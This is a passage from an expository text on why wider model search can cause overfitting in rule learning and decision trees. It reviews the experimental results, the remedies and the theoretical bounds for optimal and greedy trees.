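| Advisers tested | Winner's average score in the test | Winner's average accuracy afterwards |
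|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 79% | 66% |
| 30 | 88% | 75% |

Whether there are ten advisers or thirty, the winner's record is about 13 percentage points higher than the winner's true accuracy. The investor is still much better off choosing from thirty. This gap matters if the investor uses the record to decide how much money to hand over, but it doesn't change which adviser is the best choice.

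The same reasoning applies whenever all the candidates have taken the same test and we can tell them apart only by their scores. A higher score then means a higher expected ability. Adding candidates can't lower the best score, so on average it can't make the winner worse. Searching more can do harm only if the added candidates are worse on average than the original ones and we don't account for that when choosing.

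Suppose a bank has one rule for predicting repayment that is right 70% of the time. It adds 1,000 rules that are no better than independent coin flips and tests all of them on 20 past loans. Each coin-flip rule has a 0.59% chance of getting at least 16 loans right, so the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 99.7%. The original rule has only a 24% chance of doing so. If the bank keeps the rule with the highest score and breaks ties at random, it keeps the original rule about 8% of the time. Its expected accuracy on new loans falls from 70% to about 52%.

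With 200 past loans, the bank will almost always keep the real rule. That rule gets 140 right on average, while the best of the coin-flip rules typically gets about 123, and the chance that any of them reaches 140 is below 1 in 100,000. With 20 loans, the bank went wrong because it judged the 1,000 new rules, all of them poor, by the same standard as the one it already had reason to trust. It could have avoided the mistake by requiring a much higher score before adopting any of the new rules.

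A wider search can also improve predictions. If ten of the 1,000 added rules were right for 90% of loans, one of those ten would have the highest score on the 20 loans about 99% of the time, so the bank would gain a good deal from adding them.

### How the effect leads to errors in learning

Jensen and Cohen used this effect to explain overfitting, errors in choosing features, and oversearching, in which a wider search lowers accuracy. In each case, a program compares the best scores from pools of different sizes as if the pools were the same size.

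When a program builds a decision tree, it can either leave a node as a single leaf or choose among what may be many possible splits. Suppose the outcomes at the node are noise, and the program uses a significance test that a useless split passes 5% of the time. If the program can choose from 30 unrelated splits, the best of them passes with probability $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. *Overfitting Explained* (1997) describes the error as a comparison with the wrong reference distribution. The program compares the highest of several scores with the scores that one useless split would produce, so it adds branches that it should leave out. Pruning doesn't necessarily remove them, because most pruning methods also ignore how many subtrees the program examined, as Jensen points out in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning* (1997).

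The search can choose the wrong feature because some features offer more splits than others. A yes/no feature, such as whether an applicant owns a home, offers only one. A feature with ten categories, such as region, offers $2^9 - 1 = 511$ ways to divide the categories into two groups. Many of these splits are similar, so they aren't 511 independent tries, but they still give region a large advantage. If neither feature is related to repayment, region will usually look like the better predictor. It may look better even when home ownership has a modest real effect.

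Most research on oversearching concerns rules such as "if the applicant owns a home and has no other debts, predict repayment". With 20 yes/no features, there are 40 possible rules with one condition, 760 with two, 9,120 with three and 77,520 with four. An exhaustive search examines all 87,440 of these rules, while a greedy search that adds one condition at a time, up to four, examines only 40 + 38 + 36 + 34 = 148.

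Most of the additional rules are long and apply to few cases. Among 160 loans, a rule with four conditions applies to about ten if each condition holds for half the borrowers. If repayment were a coin flip, the chance that all ten loans were repaid would be 1 in 1,024. With 77,520 such rules, we would expect about 76 to look perfect by chance. A greedy search finds few of them because it only extends rules that already score well on more cases. The rules it examines are therefore often better, on average, than the ones it skips. This isn't guaranteed. In the earlier example with eight cases, the outcome depended on whether two numbers had the same sign, so the useful splits showed no benefit until the program combined them.

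Dietterich argued in 1995 that a learning program can do better by computing less. Training error is only a stand-in for the true error we want to minimise, so a program that stops before reaching the lowest training error may predict better than one that reaches it. But stopping early helps only if the search tends to reach good candidates first. In the adviser example, stopping a search that visits candidates in random order just means choosing from fewer advisers. An unfinished search also limits the set of models, but a size limit or a penalty is easier to tune because it does so explicitly.

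*Beyond Occam's Razor*, a paper from 2000, makes a related criticism of preferring simple models. Methods that judge a model by its complexity in effect assume that the program has searched every possible model. But a program might find one tree after searching 300 candidates and another, with the same size and training error, after searching a million. If the search that produced the 300 tends to find real patterns first, the first tree deserves more trust, although its size and fit don't show this.

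### Experiments with rule learning

Quinlan and Cameron-Jones first reported this effect in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning* (1995). They used beam search, which keeps the best $b$ rules of each length and tries to extend each by one condition. A beam width of $b = 1$ gives greedy search, and an unlimited width gives exhaustive search. On many of the real data sets they studied, a wider search led to lower accuracy. Harris, Panangadan and Prasanna (2016), in *GPU-Accelerated Parameter Optimization for Classification Rule Learning*, summarise Quinlan and Cameron-Jones's explanation, which is that any training set contains "fluke theories" that fit well but predict badly, and a more extensive search is more likely to find them.

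Quinlan and Cameron-Jones scored a rule that is right about $P$ of its $T$ cases with the Laplace estimate, $(P+1)/(T+2)$, which Webb's program also used to choose labels for the empty parts of leaves. A rule that is right about all three of its cases scores 0.8, while one that is right about 60 of 65 scores 0.91. The formula therefore adjusts for how much evidence a rule has, but not for how many rules the program has tried.

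Some extra search was still useful. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones also proposed layered search, which begins greedily and widens the beam until two successive rounds fail to find a better rule. It was often more accurate than either greedy search or a moderately wide beam.

Webb (1996), in *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules*, tested an extreme version of wide search. The standard method, a covering algorithm, finds the best rule for a class, removes the cases of that class that the rule covers, and repeats. Webb's alternative considers every possible rule. For each new case, it uses the prediction of whichever applicable rule has the highest training score. Webb compared the two methods on 16 data sets, randomly splitting each one 100 times into 80% training and 20% test data.

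The results depended on how Webb scored the rules. Under one score, the highest-ranked rules were those with no exceptions and, among those, the ones covering the most cases. With this score, using all rules was more accurate than the covering algorithm in 541 of the 1,600 comparisons and less accurate in 644, and the overall rankings of the two methods did not differ significantly. With the Laplace estimate, using all rules did significantly worse than every other method in the study. On a soybean disease data set, using all rules was 44% accurate, compared with 89% for the covering algorithm.

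The number of possible rules also seemed to matter. The covering algorithm was more accurate on four of the five data sets with the most possible rules, each with more than $10^{15}$ per class. Both methods were always right on the fifth, a set of 8,124 mushroom descriptions. On the other 11 data sets, using all rules with the first score was more accurate on six and less accurate on three. One of those three, about fitting contact lenses, has only 108 possible rules per class, but also only 24 cases. On that data set, using all rules was right 66% of the time and the covering algorithm was right 81% of the time.

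Webb suggests that flukes are common when there are many possible rules and the training data don't clearly show where the outcome changes. The mushroom and contact lens data fit this explanation well, as does the loan example, where coin-flip rules caused trouble with 20 loans but not with 200. But Webb noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, which came from just 16 data sets. The covering algorithm also used an exhaustive search to find each rule, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a wider search from the effect of choosing a separate rule for every new case.

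In *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) separately varied the scoring formula and the width of the search. They tested nine formulas on 22 data sets, with beam widths up to exhaustive search, and estimated accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation. Wider search improved accuracy with some simple formulas, including precision (the share of the cases a rule covers that belong to the predicted class), but reduced it with more complex formulas that work well in greedy search. With the Laplace estimate, accuracy fluctuated within about one percentage point and showed no steady trend.

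One of the formulas that lost accuracy, the relative cost measure, weighs the share of positive cases that a rule covers against the share of negative ones. The rules that exhaustive search found with this formula predicted slightly worse, by little more than one percentage point. Larger models can't explain that loss, because these sets of rules were smaller, with an average of 13.1 conditions in total instead of 16.3.

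Janssen and Fürnkranz point out that a greedy search uses its scoring formula both to choose which unfinished rules to extend and to rate the finished ones. Precision is a poor guide to which rules to extend, so it gains from an exhaustive search, which doesn't need that guidance. Another formula may work well in greedy search because it guides the search well, but that doesn't make it good at picking one finished rule out of thousands. When the program learned only one rule per class, plus a default prediction, exhaustive search improved accuracy with eight of the nine formulas. With precision, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.6%, although the rules became longer.

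A wider search therefore doesn't always make learned rules predict worse. Its effect depends on how well the score separates real patterns from flukes. The losses in this larger study were mostly modest.

### Experiments with lookahead in trees

Lookahead is the usual way to search harder for a decision tree without trying every tree. Before choosing a split, the program evaluates the splits that could follow it. With 100 yes/no features, a greedy program building a tree of depth two compares 100 possible splits at the root and 100 at each of the two nodes below, or 300 in total. A program that looks two steps ahead compares $100^3$, or one million, combinations of these three splits.

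On the ten loans from the beginning, a search that looks two steps ahead chooses the depth-two tree that first cuts at 32. That tree fits those loans better than the greedy tree does, but it predicts new loans better only if the narrow income bands are real.

Murthy and Salzberg (1995), in *Lookahead and Pathology in Decision Tree Induction*, compared a very large number of trees built with and without limited lookahead. The trees built without lookahead, called greedy trees, were just as accurate and took much less computation to build. Lookahead sometimes produced trees that were larger and less accurate, which Murthy and Salzberg called pathology. This finding counts against assuming that lookahead will be worth the extra computation, but it doesn't show that lookahead usually makes predictions worse.

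Later studies have been more favourable to lookahead. Organ, Kayış and Khaniyev (2023), in *Rolling Lookahead Learning for Optimal Classification Trees*, build a tree as follows:

1. Find the best possible tree of depth two for all the training cases.
2. Keep only its first split and use it to divide the cases into two groups.
3. Find the best tree of depth two for each group, again keep only the first split, and continue down to the chosen depth.

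For a tree of depth three, this method takes three moderate-sized searches, while greedy building takes seven small ones and a fully optimal method takes one large one. Organ and colleagues report that their method outperformed both in 808 of 1,330 problem instances, or 61%. Its largest improvements in test accuracy were 14.4% over the greedy approach and 23.6% over the optimal one.

Organ and colleagues take these results as evidence that limited lookahead avoids the pathology of searching too far ahead. That may be part of the explanation, but they also say that the kind of solvers they discuss rarely finish within hours, even on problems of moderate size. On a data set with about 50,000 cases and 135 features, one of the fastest had made no progress towards proving optimality after 30 minutes. Some of the "optimal" trees may therefore have done worse because the search was unfinished.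 Only tests with solvers that finish can show whether optimal trees overfit more.

Other methods look ahead more selectively. Last and Roizman (2013), in *Avoiding the Look-Ahead Pathology of Decision Tree Learning*, look ahead only when several features have nearly the same immediate score, and use separate validation data to choose between the resulting subtrees. Their method was more accurate than J48, a widely used version of the greedy C4.5 method, across 20 benchmark data sets. Because it both limits the number of extra candidates and judges them on data not used to find them, the result doesn't show which precaution mattered more.

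*Sparse Lookahead for Interpretable Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method that searches thoroughly near the root and splits greedily near the leaves. It runs more than 100 times faster than leading optimal methods with almost no loss of performance. Greedy splits near the leaves do little harm because only a few splits remain. These nodes also contain the fewest cases, so splits that fit the training data only by chance are most likely there, and a more thorough search would probably find many of them.

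Lookahead can also help when features are useful only in combination. *Efficient Lookahead Decision Trees* (Kiossou, Schaus and colleagues, 2024) describes it as performing strongly when features interact a great deal or when the signal is weak compared with the noise. The second case is surprising, because we would expect the most flukes when the signal is weak. It suggests that building trees greedily also leads to many mistakes in that case. *Next-Depth Lookahead Tree* (2025), which adds the expected gain at the next level to the immediate gain of each split, reports results comparable to or better than those of ordinary trees. The pathology that Murthy and Salzberg found doesn't affect every form of lookahead.

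### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to require a higher score when there are more candidates. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the acceptable chance of a false success by the number of candidates. To keep the chance that any of 30 guessing advisers passes at no more than 5%, the investor must set a passing score that each has at most a 5%/30, or 0.17%, chance of reaching. That score is 13 correct days out of 14.

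With this correction, most skilled advisers fail. Someone who is right on 80% of days has a 70% chance of reaching 11 correct days but only a 20% chance of reaching 13. The correction is also stricter than necessary if the candidates resemble each other, as neighbouring income thresholds do. It can also be hard to say how many candidates to count. The greedy rule search above examines 148 rules, but which of the 87,440 rules it examines depends on the data.

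Jensen applied the Bonferroni correction to pruning by adjusting a significance test for the number of subtrees the program examined at a node, and found that this "Bonferroni pruning" led to better models. The result supports the view that multiple comparisons are an important cause of overfitting, since there would otherwise be little reason to expect the adjustment to help.

A randomisation test does not require counting the candidates. The analyst shuffles the recorded outcomes among the training cases, so that any remaining connection with the features is due to chance, then runs the whole search again and notes the best score. After many repetitions, these scores show how well the best candidate would do if the features and outcomes were unrelated. The test accounts for similarities between candidates because every repetition includes the same candidates. But it requires a lot of computation.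 The exact solver in Tu and Fan's experiments took a median of 98 seconds to find a tree of depth three, so 1,000 repetitions at that speed would take about 27 hours.

*Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* (2006) uses this idea to adjust the scores of rules. Even a score that is unbiased for a single rule becomes too optimistic once a program has picked the highest of many. A common partial remedy is the m-estimate,

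$$\frac{p + m\,\frac{P}{P+N}}{p+n+m},$$

where $p$ and $n$ are the numbers of positive and negative cases that the rule covers, and $P$ and $N$ are the totals in the training data. The formula adds $m$ imaginary cases with the same share of positives as the whole data set. If half of all cases are positive and $m = 22$, a rule that covers five positive cases and no negative ones scores 0.59 instead of 1. But the score is the same whether the program has tried ten rules or a million. As Harris and colleagues describe the 2006 method, it uses randomisation tests to find the most significant rule of each length. Long rules then no longer gain an advantage simply because there are more of them.

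The remaining remedy is to use new data. If the investor tests the winning adviser for another 14 days, a guesser has a 2.87% chance of passing, however many advisers took the first test. A program can likewise use new data to compare the best model from a narrow search with the best from a wide search. Each search then has only one candidate in the final comparison, so the wide search no longer has an unfair advantage from trying more models. Setting data aside leaves fewer cases for fitting, which is why methods with a separate pruning set often did worse in Esposito and colleagues' study. Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently but repeats the search many times.

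Harris and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the width of the search separately for each of 1,000 artificial data sets. They tested all 72 combinations of nine beam widths and eight values of $m$ with three-fold cross-validation, which takes 216 searches per data set before the final one. They then compared the precision of the chosen setting on separate test data with that of a standard setting that previous studies had recommended.

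Choosing both the beam width and $m$ by cross-validation gave better results than the standard setting on 511 data sets, worse results on 416 and equal results on 73. Choosing only the beam width gave better results on 419 and worse results on 403, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cross-validation selected wide beams more often when it also chose $m$, which fits the idea that a wider search does less harm if the score penalizes rules with little evidence more heavily. Even with at least 50,000 training cases in each data set, tuning both settings gave worse results than the standard setting on about two data sets in five.

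## How large should a tree be for a given amount of data?

A tree can predict badly because it is too small to express the real pattern, because there are too few training cases to show which tree of its size is best, or because the program didn't find the best-fitting tree. Raising the size limit helps if the tree is too small. But it also gives the program more trees to choose from, so the program needs more data to choose well.

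### Three parts of the error

Let $R_{\min}$ be the lowest true error that any model could have, which is above zero when outcomes are noisy. A model's excess error is its true error minus $R_{\min}$. As before, $h^*$ is the allowed model with the lowest true error and $\hat h$ the one with the lowest training error. Write $\tilde h$ for the model that the program actually returns, which may not be $\hat h$ if the search is greedy or runs out of time. Then

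$$R(\tilde h) - R_{\min} = \underbrace{R(h^*) - R_{\min}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - R(h^*)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde h) - R(\hat h)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error is the error added by restricting the set of models. Estimation error is the error added by choosing among them by training error, which depends partly on luck. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) adds a third part to this usual split, optimisation error, which comes from an imperfect search. The paper averages each part over possible training sets, but the sum also holds for a single training set.

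We can calculate all three parts for the greedy loan tree of depth two because we invented both worlds that the loans might come from.

| | Noisy world | World with real bands |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error | 20% | 0% |
| Approximation error | 0 points | 10 points |
| Estimation error | 6 points | 0 points |
| Optimisation error | −6 points | 10 points |
| True error of the greedy tree | 20% | 20% |

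In the noisy world, a single cut at 40 is the best possible model, so the depth limit adds no error. The best-fitting tree of depth two is wrong 26% of the time, 6 points more than the single cut, and greedy search avoids those 6 points only because it fails to find that tree. Optimisation error can be negative in this way because it compares true errors, while the search is designed to minimise training error. If the bands are real, no tree of depth two can represent both, which adds 10 points of error. Greedy search adds another 10 by missing the tree that captures one band.

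A higher cap on depth or number of leaves can lower approximation error and never increases it, but it usually raises estimation error. More training cases lower estimation error. A more thorough search usually lowers optimisation error but takes more computing time.

Bottou and Bousquet distinguish problems limited by the amount of data from problems limited by computing time. A program with little data and plenty of time can search thoroughly, but when time is short, a rough search on many cases can predict better than a precise search on few. In their analysis of linear models, methods that update the model after each randomly chosen case were the worst at minimising training error but predicted best for a given amount of computing time. The analysis doesn't cover trees, but someone with a million cases and ten minutes faces a similar choice between running CART on all the cases and running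 an exact solver on a small sample.

### Why the number of trees matters

If the analyst fixes a model before seeing the data, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its training error is more than $t$ below its true error is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. This bound doesn't apply directly to $\hat h$, because the choice of $\hat h$ depends on all the training cases and so its losses on those cases aren't independent.

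The usual solution is to limit the chance that any model in the set looks much better than it is. With $|H|$ models, that chance is at most $|H|\,e^{-2nt^2}$. We also need $h^*$ not to look much worse than it is. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with finite hypothesis classes*, combines the two requirements and shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat h) - R(h^*) \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{|H|+1}{\delta}}.$$

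With 1,000 training cases and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is 14 percentage points for 1,000 models and 44 points for $10^{40}$ models. The bound grows so slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

*On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (Xu, Ghosh and Tan, 2026) shows that trees with at most $L$ leaves can divide $n$ cases with $d$ numeric features in at most $(dn)^L$ ways. Such a tree needs at most $L-1$ splits. Each split uses one of the $d$ features and takes its threshold from one of the $n$ cases. That case can also identify the leaf to split, since it lies in that leaf, so there are at most $dn$ choices for each split. With 1,000 cases, ten features and ten leaves, the limit is $10{,}000^{10} = 10^{40}$.

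However, we can't put this number directly into the bound. The argument requires a list of models fixed before anyone sees the data, but CART and many exact solvers take their thresholds from the training cases, so a new sample would produce a different list. The best tree, $h^*$, may not be on the list, because it may cut at an income that no borrower in the sample has. Xu and colleagues explain that counting is enough if the features of the cases are fixed and only their outcomes vary. But the bound would then cover only new outcomes for the same borrowers, and the bank wants to predict for new borrowers.

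The standard remedy is to imagine a second sample of $n$ cases from the same source. If a model's training error is far below its true error, it is probably also well below the model's error on the second sample. We can therefore compare models on the combined $2n$ cases and count two trees as one if they label all of those cases identically. The resulting theorem, as given in Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization*, limits the chance that any model's training error and true error differ by more than $\epsilon$ to

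$$4\,m_H(2n)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/8},$$

where $m_H(2n)$ is the largest number of different ways in which the models can label $2n$ cases. For trees with two possible labels per leaf, this number is at most $(4dn)^L$. Allowing any threshold therefore adds little to the logarithm, which is still roughly $L\ln(dn)$.

Another measure of the flexibility of a set of models is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models can label in every possible way. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022), in *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, found the exact VC dimension of trees with one split. It is 6 with ten numeric features and 9 with a hundred, so many more features add little flexibility. They also proved that the VC dimension of trees with $L$ leaves and $d$ features grows no faster than $L\log(Ld)$.

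### A guarantee for the best-fitting tree

Xu and colleagues also prove a sharper result for regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class. Each leaf predicts the average outcome of its training cases, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Let $E_L$ be the lowest excess error that any tree with at most $L$ leaves could have. With high probability, and for every $L$ at once, the best-fitting tree with at most $L$ leaves has an excess error of at most

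$$3E_L + C\,\frac{L\ln(nd)}{n}.$$

Here $C$ depends on the range of the outcomes, the amount of noise and the required probability. We can bring the factor of 3 as close to 1 as we like by accepting a larger $C$. The best-fitting tree therefore does nearly as well as the best tree of its size, apart from an extra error that rises with the number of leaves and falls with the number of cases.

The proof assumes that the cases come independently from one source, that the average outcome for any given features stays within known limits, and that extreme noise is no more common than under a bell curve. It needs no assumption about how the features are distributed, how deep the tree is or how many cases each leaf holds. Most earlier theory for optimal trees covered only trees that cut each region at its midpoint, which practical methods rarely do. If the noise has only a finite fourth moment, as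 might be true of income data, the bound has roughly $\sqrt n$ in place of $n$.

If we knew where the best tree makes its cuts, we would only have to estimate the leaf averages, and the resulting error would be of order $L/n$. Having to find the cuts as well multiplies this by a factor of $\ln(nd)$. With ten features, the factor is 9.2 for 1,000 cases and 13.8 for 100,000, which is small considering how many trees there are to choose from.

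For classification trees, the cost is of order

$$\left(\frac{L\ln(nd)}{n}\right)^{(1+\rho)/(2+\rho)},$$

where a larger $\rho$ means that fewer cases have a nearly even chance of either outcome. Such cases cause difficulty because it takes a lot of data to tell which outcome is more likely. If we assume nothing about how common they are, $\rho = 0$ and the exponent is one half. With ten leaves, ten features and 1,000 cases, the fraction in brackets is 0.09, but its square root is 0.30. If almost every case has a clear answer, the exponent is close to 1 and the cost is similar to that for regression.

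Penalties on tree size also differ between regression and classification. For regression, Xu and colleagues show that a fixed penalty per leaf works well if it is of order $\ln(nd)/n$, so it should shrink as the data grow. For classification, their result uses a penalty proportional to $L^\theta$, with $\theta$ between one half and 1. With no assumption about unclear cases, they recommend $\theta = 1/2$, so each additional leaf adds less to the penalty than the one before. They suggest this may be why solvers for optimal classification trees tend to cap the number of leaves instead of penalizing it.

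### How the best size grows with the data

To see what the regression result implies, set all the constants to 1 and suppose that the approximation error is $1/L$. The total is then

$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{L\ln(nd)}{n},$$

which is smallest at $L = \sqrt{n/\ln(nd)}$. With ten features, the best size is about 10 leaves for 1,000 cases and about 85 for 100,000.

| Leaves | Approximation error | Total with 1,000 cases | Total with 100,000 cases |
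|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.246 | 0.201 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.192 | 0.101 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.234 | 0.053 |
| 85 | 0.012 | 0.795 | 0.024 |
| 170 | 0.006 | 1.572 | 0.029 |

A hundred times as much data justifies only about eight times as many leaves. A tree with half or twice the best number of leaves has a total only 25% higher, so the exact number doesn't matter much. Extra features matter even less, since having 1,000 instead of ten lowers the best size for 1,000 cases only from about 10 leaves to about 8.5.

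A tree with 85 leaves needs a depth of at least seven, which is more than most exact solvers can handle. With 100,000 cases, an analyst may therefore have to choose between an undersized tree from an exact solver and a larger one from a greedy search. The small tree has more approximation error, and the larger one may have more optimisation error.

These numbers aren't recommendations. The theorem doesn't give a value for $C$, and if it were 10 instead of 1, the best sizes would be about 3 and 27 leaves. The approximation error depends on the unknown pattern. If this error fell as $1/L^2$, the best sizes would be about 6 and 24 leaves. If a tree with eight leaves could represent the pattern exactly, we would have no reason to use more, however much data we had.

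The guarantees also hold only for most of the training sets that a source could produce, so they don't show whether a particular data set is an exception. They can also be very loose. Sutherland calculates that the simple bound would require about 28 billion cases to guarantee, with a probability of only 50%, that a 100-megabyte neural network is within 20 percentage points of the best one of its size. This is partly because the bound counts two almost identical networks as separate chances to go wrong. A useless bound isn't evidence that a model will predict badly, since some models fit their training data perfectly and still predict well.

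In practice, the size still has to be chosen using validation data. Xu and colleagues show that choosing the penalty this way preserves the rate at which the error falls as data accumulate. A bound can also help rank sizes even when it is far above the actual error, because the ranking depends only on how quickly the bound rises with each leaf. Leboeuf and colleagues used bounds to prune trees without cross-validation. On 25 data sets, both versions of their method clearly outperformed cost-complexity and reduced-error pruning overall.

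### When greedy search misses the pattern

Xu and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the best-fitting tree, which CART may not find. *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* (Vu and Watson, 2026) proves a separate result for averages of many greedy trees, assuming that greedy splits keep capturing a fixed share of the remaining signal within a reasonable number of steps.

The exclusive-or pattern, in which the outcome depends only on whether two yes/no features agree, is the standard example of how greedy splitting can fail. If we code the features as 1 and −1, the outcome is $x_1x_2$. As in the earlier example with eight cases, a first split on either feature brings no gain.

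If we now add 98 features unrelated to the outcome, each of the 100 features will show a small gain by chance in a finite sample, and the largest gain will belong to an irrelevant feature about 98% of the time. Splitting on that feature halves the data and leaves the same problem on both sides. *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* (2026) studies a rule that stops splitting once the apparent gain is no larger than noise could produce. That rule would usually leave this tree with no splits.

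Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, calculate how rarely a greedy tree escapes. For any given new case, the chance that its path through the tree ever tests $x_1$ or $x_2$ is at most

$$\frac{2(\log_2 n + 2)}{d-1}.$$

The proof starts by deleting $x_1$ from the data. The remaining features then have no connection with the outcome, so the greedy method chooses them in random order. Deleting $x_2$ instead has the same effect. On the full data, the method makes the same choices as in these two versions until it picks $x_1$ or $x_2$. It has few chances to do so, because each split roughly halves the data and a path is only about $\log_2 n$ splits long. With 1,000 features, the limit is 2.4% for 1,000 cases and only 4.4% for a million.

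With 101 features and up to about 8.4 million cases, any greedy tree has an expected excess error at least half that of always predicting the average. This number of cases doubles with every four additional features. Pruning doesn't help, and averaging many greedy trees doesn't remove the exponential growth. For the best-fitting tree of depth two, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

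Tan and colleagues also describe which patterns cause this trouble, writing each pattern as a sum of products of features. Greedy search can work if the terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new feature, barring exact cancellations between terms. The pattern $x_1 + x_1x_2$ meets this condition, so a split on $x_1$ improves the fit and a split on $x_2$ then improves it further. The pattern $x_1x_2$ alone fails the condition because its only term introduces two features at once.

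When the condition holds, the data a greedy tree needs also grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, but greedy search can still need many more cases than exact search. For a rule that requires all of $s$ features to be true, such as approving a loan only if all five warning signs are absent, the number of cases needed grows roughly as $4^s$ for greedy search and at most about $2^s$ for exact search. With five signs, that is 1,024 against 32, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

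Looking two steps ahead solves the basic exclusive-or problem. Zou and colleagues prove that their method, which is exact over two levels, finds a tree with no training mistakes on this problem. But a pattern that depends on the product of three features requires looking three steps ahead. With 100 features, Tan and colleagues' estimate of the computation required implies checking on the order of a million combinations at each split. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) constructs data on which greedy trees do barely better than guessing, while trees built with enough lookahead are almost always right.

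Greedy trees can also be much larger than necessary even when there is no sampling error. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) studies a greedy method that is given the true pattern and always splits on the most influential feature, the one most likely to change the outcome if its value is flipped. For some patterns that a tree with $s$ leaves can represent, this method needs roughly $s^{\log s}$ leaves to approximate the pattern closely. The paper also proves an upper limit on the size when all combinations of features are equally likely, and *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Soltani Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) extends that kind of guarantee to less even distributions. These guarantees don't help CART on the exclusive-or pattern. Flipping $x_1$ always changes the outcome there, so $x_1$ is highly influential, but CART's scores don't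 reflect this because each is computed from one feature alone.

The failure also depends on the first split having almost exactly zero gain. Tan and colleagues simulated the pattern $x_1x_2 + 0.02x_1$ with 10 to 50 features and up to 32,768 cases. The number of cases CART needed grew exponentially with the number of features when they left out the small extra term, but not when they included it and the outcomes had no noise. Chance correlations in $n$ cases are typically about $1/\sqrt n$, so an effect of 0.02 starts to stand out once there are well over 2,500 cases. Tan and colleagues' main results assume independent yes/no features that are each true half the time, and they acknowledge that this is unlikely to hold in any real data set.

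## Do optimal trees predict better than greedy ones?

Greedy search fails on certain patterns, but those examples don't show how often it fails on real data. Studies have found conflicting results on whether optimal trees predict better, mostly because they compared trees of different sizes. When both methods have the same depth limit, optimal trees are on average one to two percentage points more accurate. When only the greedy tree can grow freely, it is about as accurate as the optimal tree, but much larger.

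### Greedy trees and known true trees

In 1995 no program could find optimal trees for data sets of a useful size, so Murthy and Salzberg, in *Decision Tree Induction*, worked backwards. They generated a random tree first, and then drew random cases and labelled them with that tree. Because they gave neighbouring regions different classes, no smaller tree could fit the data perfectly as long as every region contained enough cases. For each setting they drew 100 such trees and 50 training sets from each, and grew a greedy tree on every training set. They then measured accuracy on new cases without noise. With 1,000 training cases and two features, the 5,000 greedy trees in each row had these averages:

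| Leaves in the true tree | Test accuracy of greedy trees | Leaves in greedy trees | Depth of greedy trees (true depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.5% | 9.8 | 4.8 (3) |
| 16 | 98.7% | 20.7 | 7.2 (4) |
| 32 | 97.2% | 40.4 | 9.3 (5) |
| 64 | 94.3% | 71.7 | 11.5 (6) |

The longest path in a greedy tree was up to twice as long as in the true tree. But few cases followed the long paths, and on average a new case passed through almost the same number of splits in both trees. The fall in accuracy down the table comes partly from having fewer cases per leaf. When the training set grew with the true tree, to keep 25 cases per leaf, accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 96.4%. For trees with 16 leaves, going from two features to twelve lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

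These results made greedy search look good, and they probably understate how good it was. The true tree is always right because it produced the labels, but an exact solver would have seen only the 1,000 training cases and would have misplaced some thresholds too. The greedy trees' mistakes therefore include estimation error as well as the optimisation error that Murthy and Salzberg wanted to measure. However, the greedy trees could grow as large as necessary, so the experiment doesn't show how well greedy search works under a size limit.

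### Better in 2017, worse in 2021

In 2017, Bertsimas and Dunn wrote the search for a tree as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and gave it to a general-purpose solver. At each depth from one to four, they compared the solver's trees with CART trees cut back to the same depth. They used 53 public data sets with up to a few thousand cases each. They randomly divided each data set five times, using half for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing.

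The solver's trees were more accurate than CART's by about one to two percentage points on average, and did better on roughly twice as many data sets as they did worse. The difference was largest at depth two. Most runs stopped at a time limit, set between 30 minutes and two hours, so most of these trees were not proven optimal. Bertsimas and Dunn thought this might explain the smaller gains at depths three and four. When they removed CART's depth limit, its trees grew up to ten levels deep and averaged 80.7% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the solver's trees of depth four.

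*Non-Greedy Algorithms for Decision Tree Optimization* (Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion. CART was often more accurate than two methods for optimal trees, and the paper questioned whether the word "optimal" was deserved. An earlier version, *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (2019), describes much of the design. CART's trees could grow to a depth of 30 before pruning, while the optimal trees had at most four levels. For the optimal trees, Zharmagambetov and colleagues copied the accuracies that Bertsimas and Dunn had published, because they couldn't obtain the program. Those trees did well on small data sets, such as one about iris flowers, but were the least accurate in most other cases, which Zharmagambetov and colleagues attributed to the limited depth.

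The 2021 version added GOSDT, an exact solver that penalizes each leaf. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the penalty was so high that GOSDT's trees averaged at most 3.4 leaves on any data set. The solver also reached its two-hour time limit on most data sets.

Tree alternating optimisation, which starts from an existing tree and improves it one node at a time, was the most accurate method in both versions. At each node, it checks which branch would classify each case correctly, given the rest of the tree, and picks the split that sends the most cases down the correct branch. No step can raise the training error. For splits on one feature, the method started from pruned CART trees and made them more accurate on most data sets. So in the study most critical of optimal trees, fitting the training data more closely than CART usually improved predictions.

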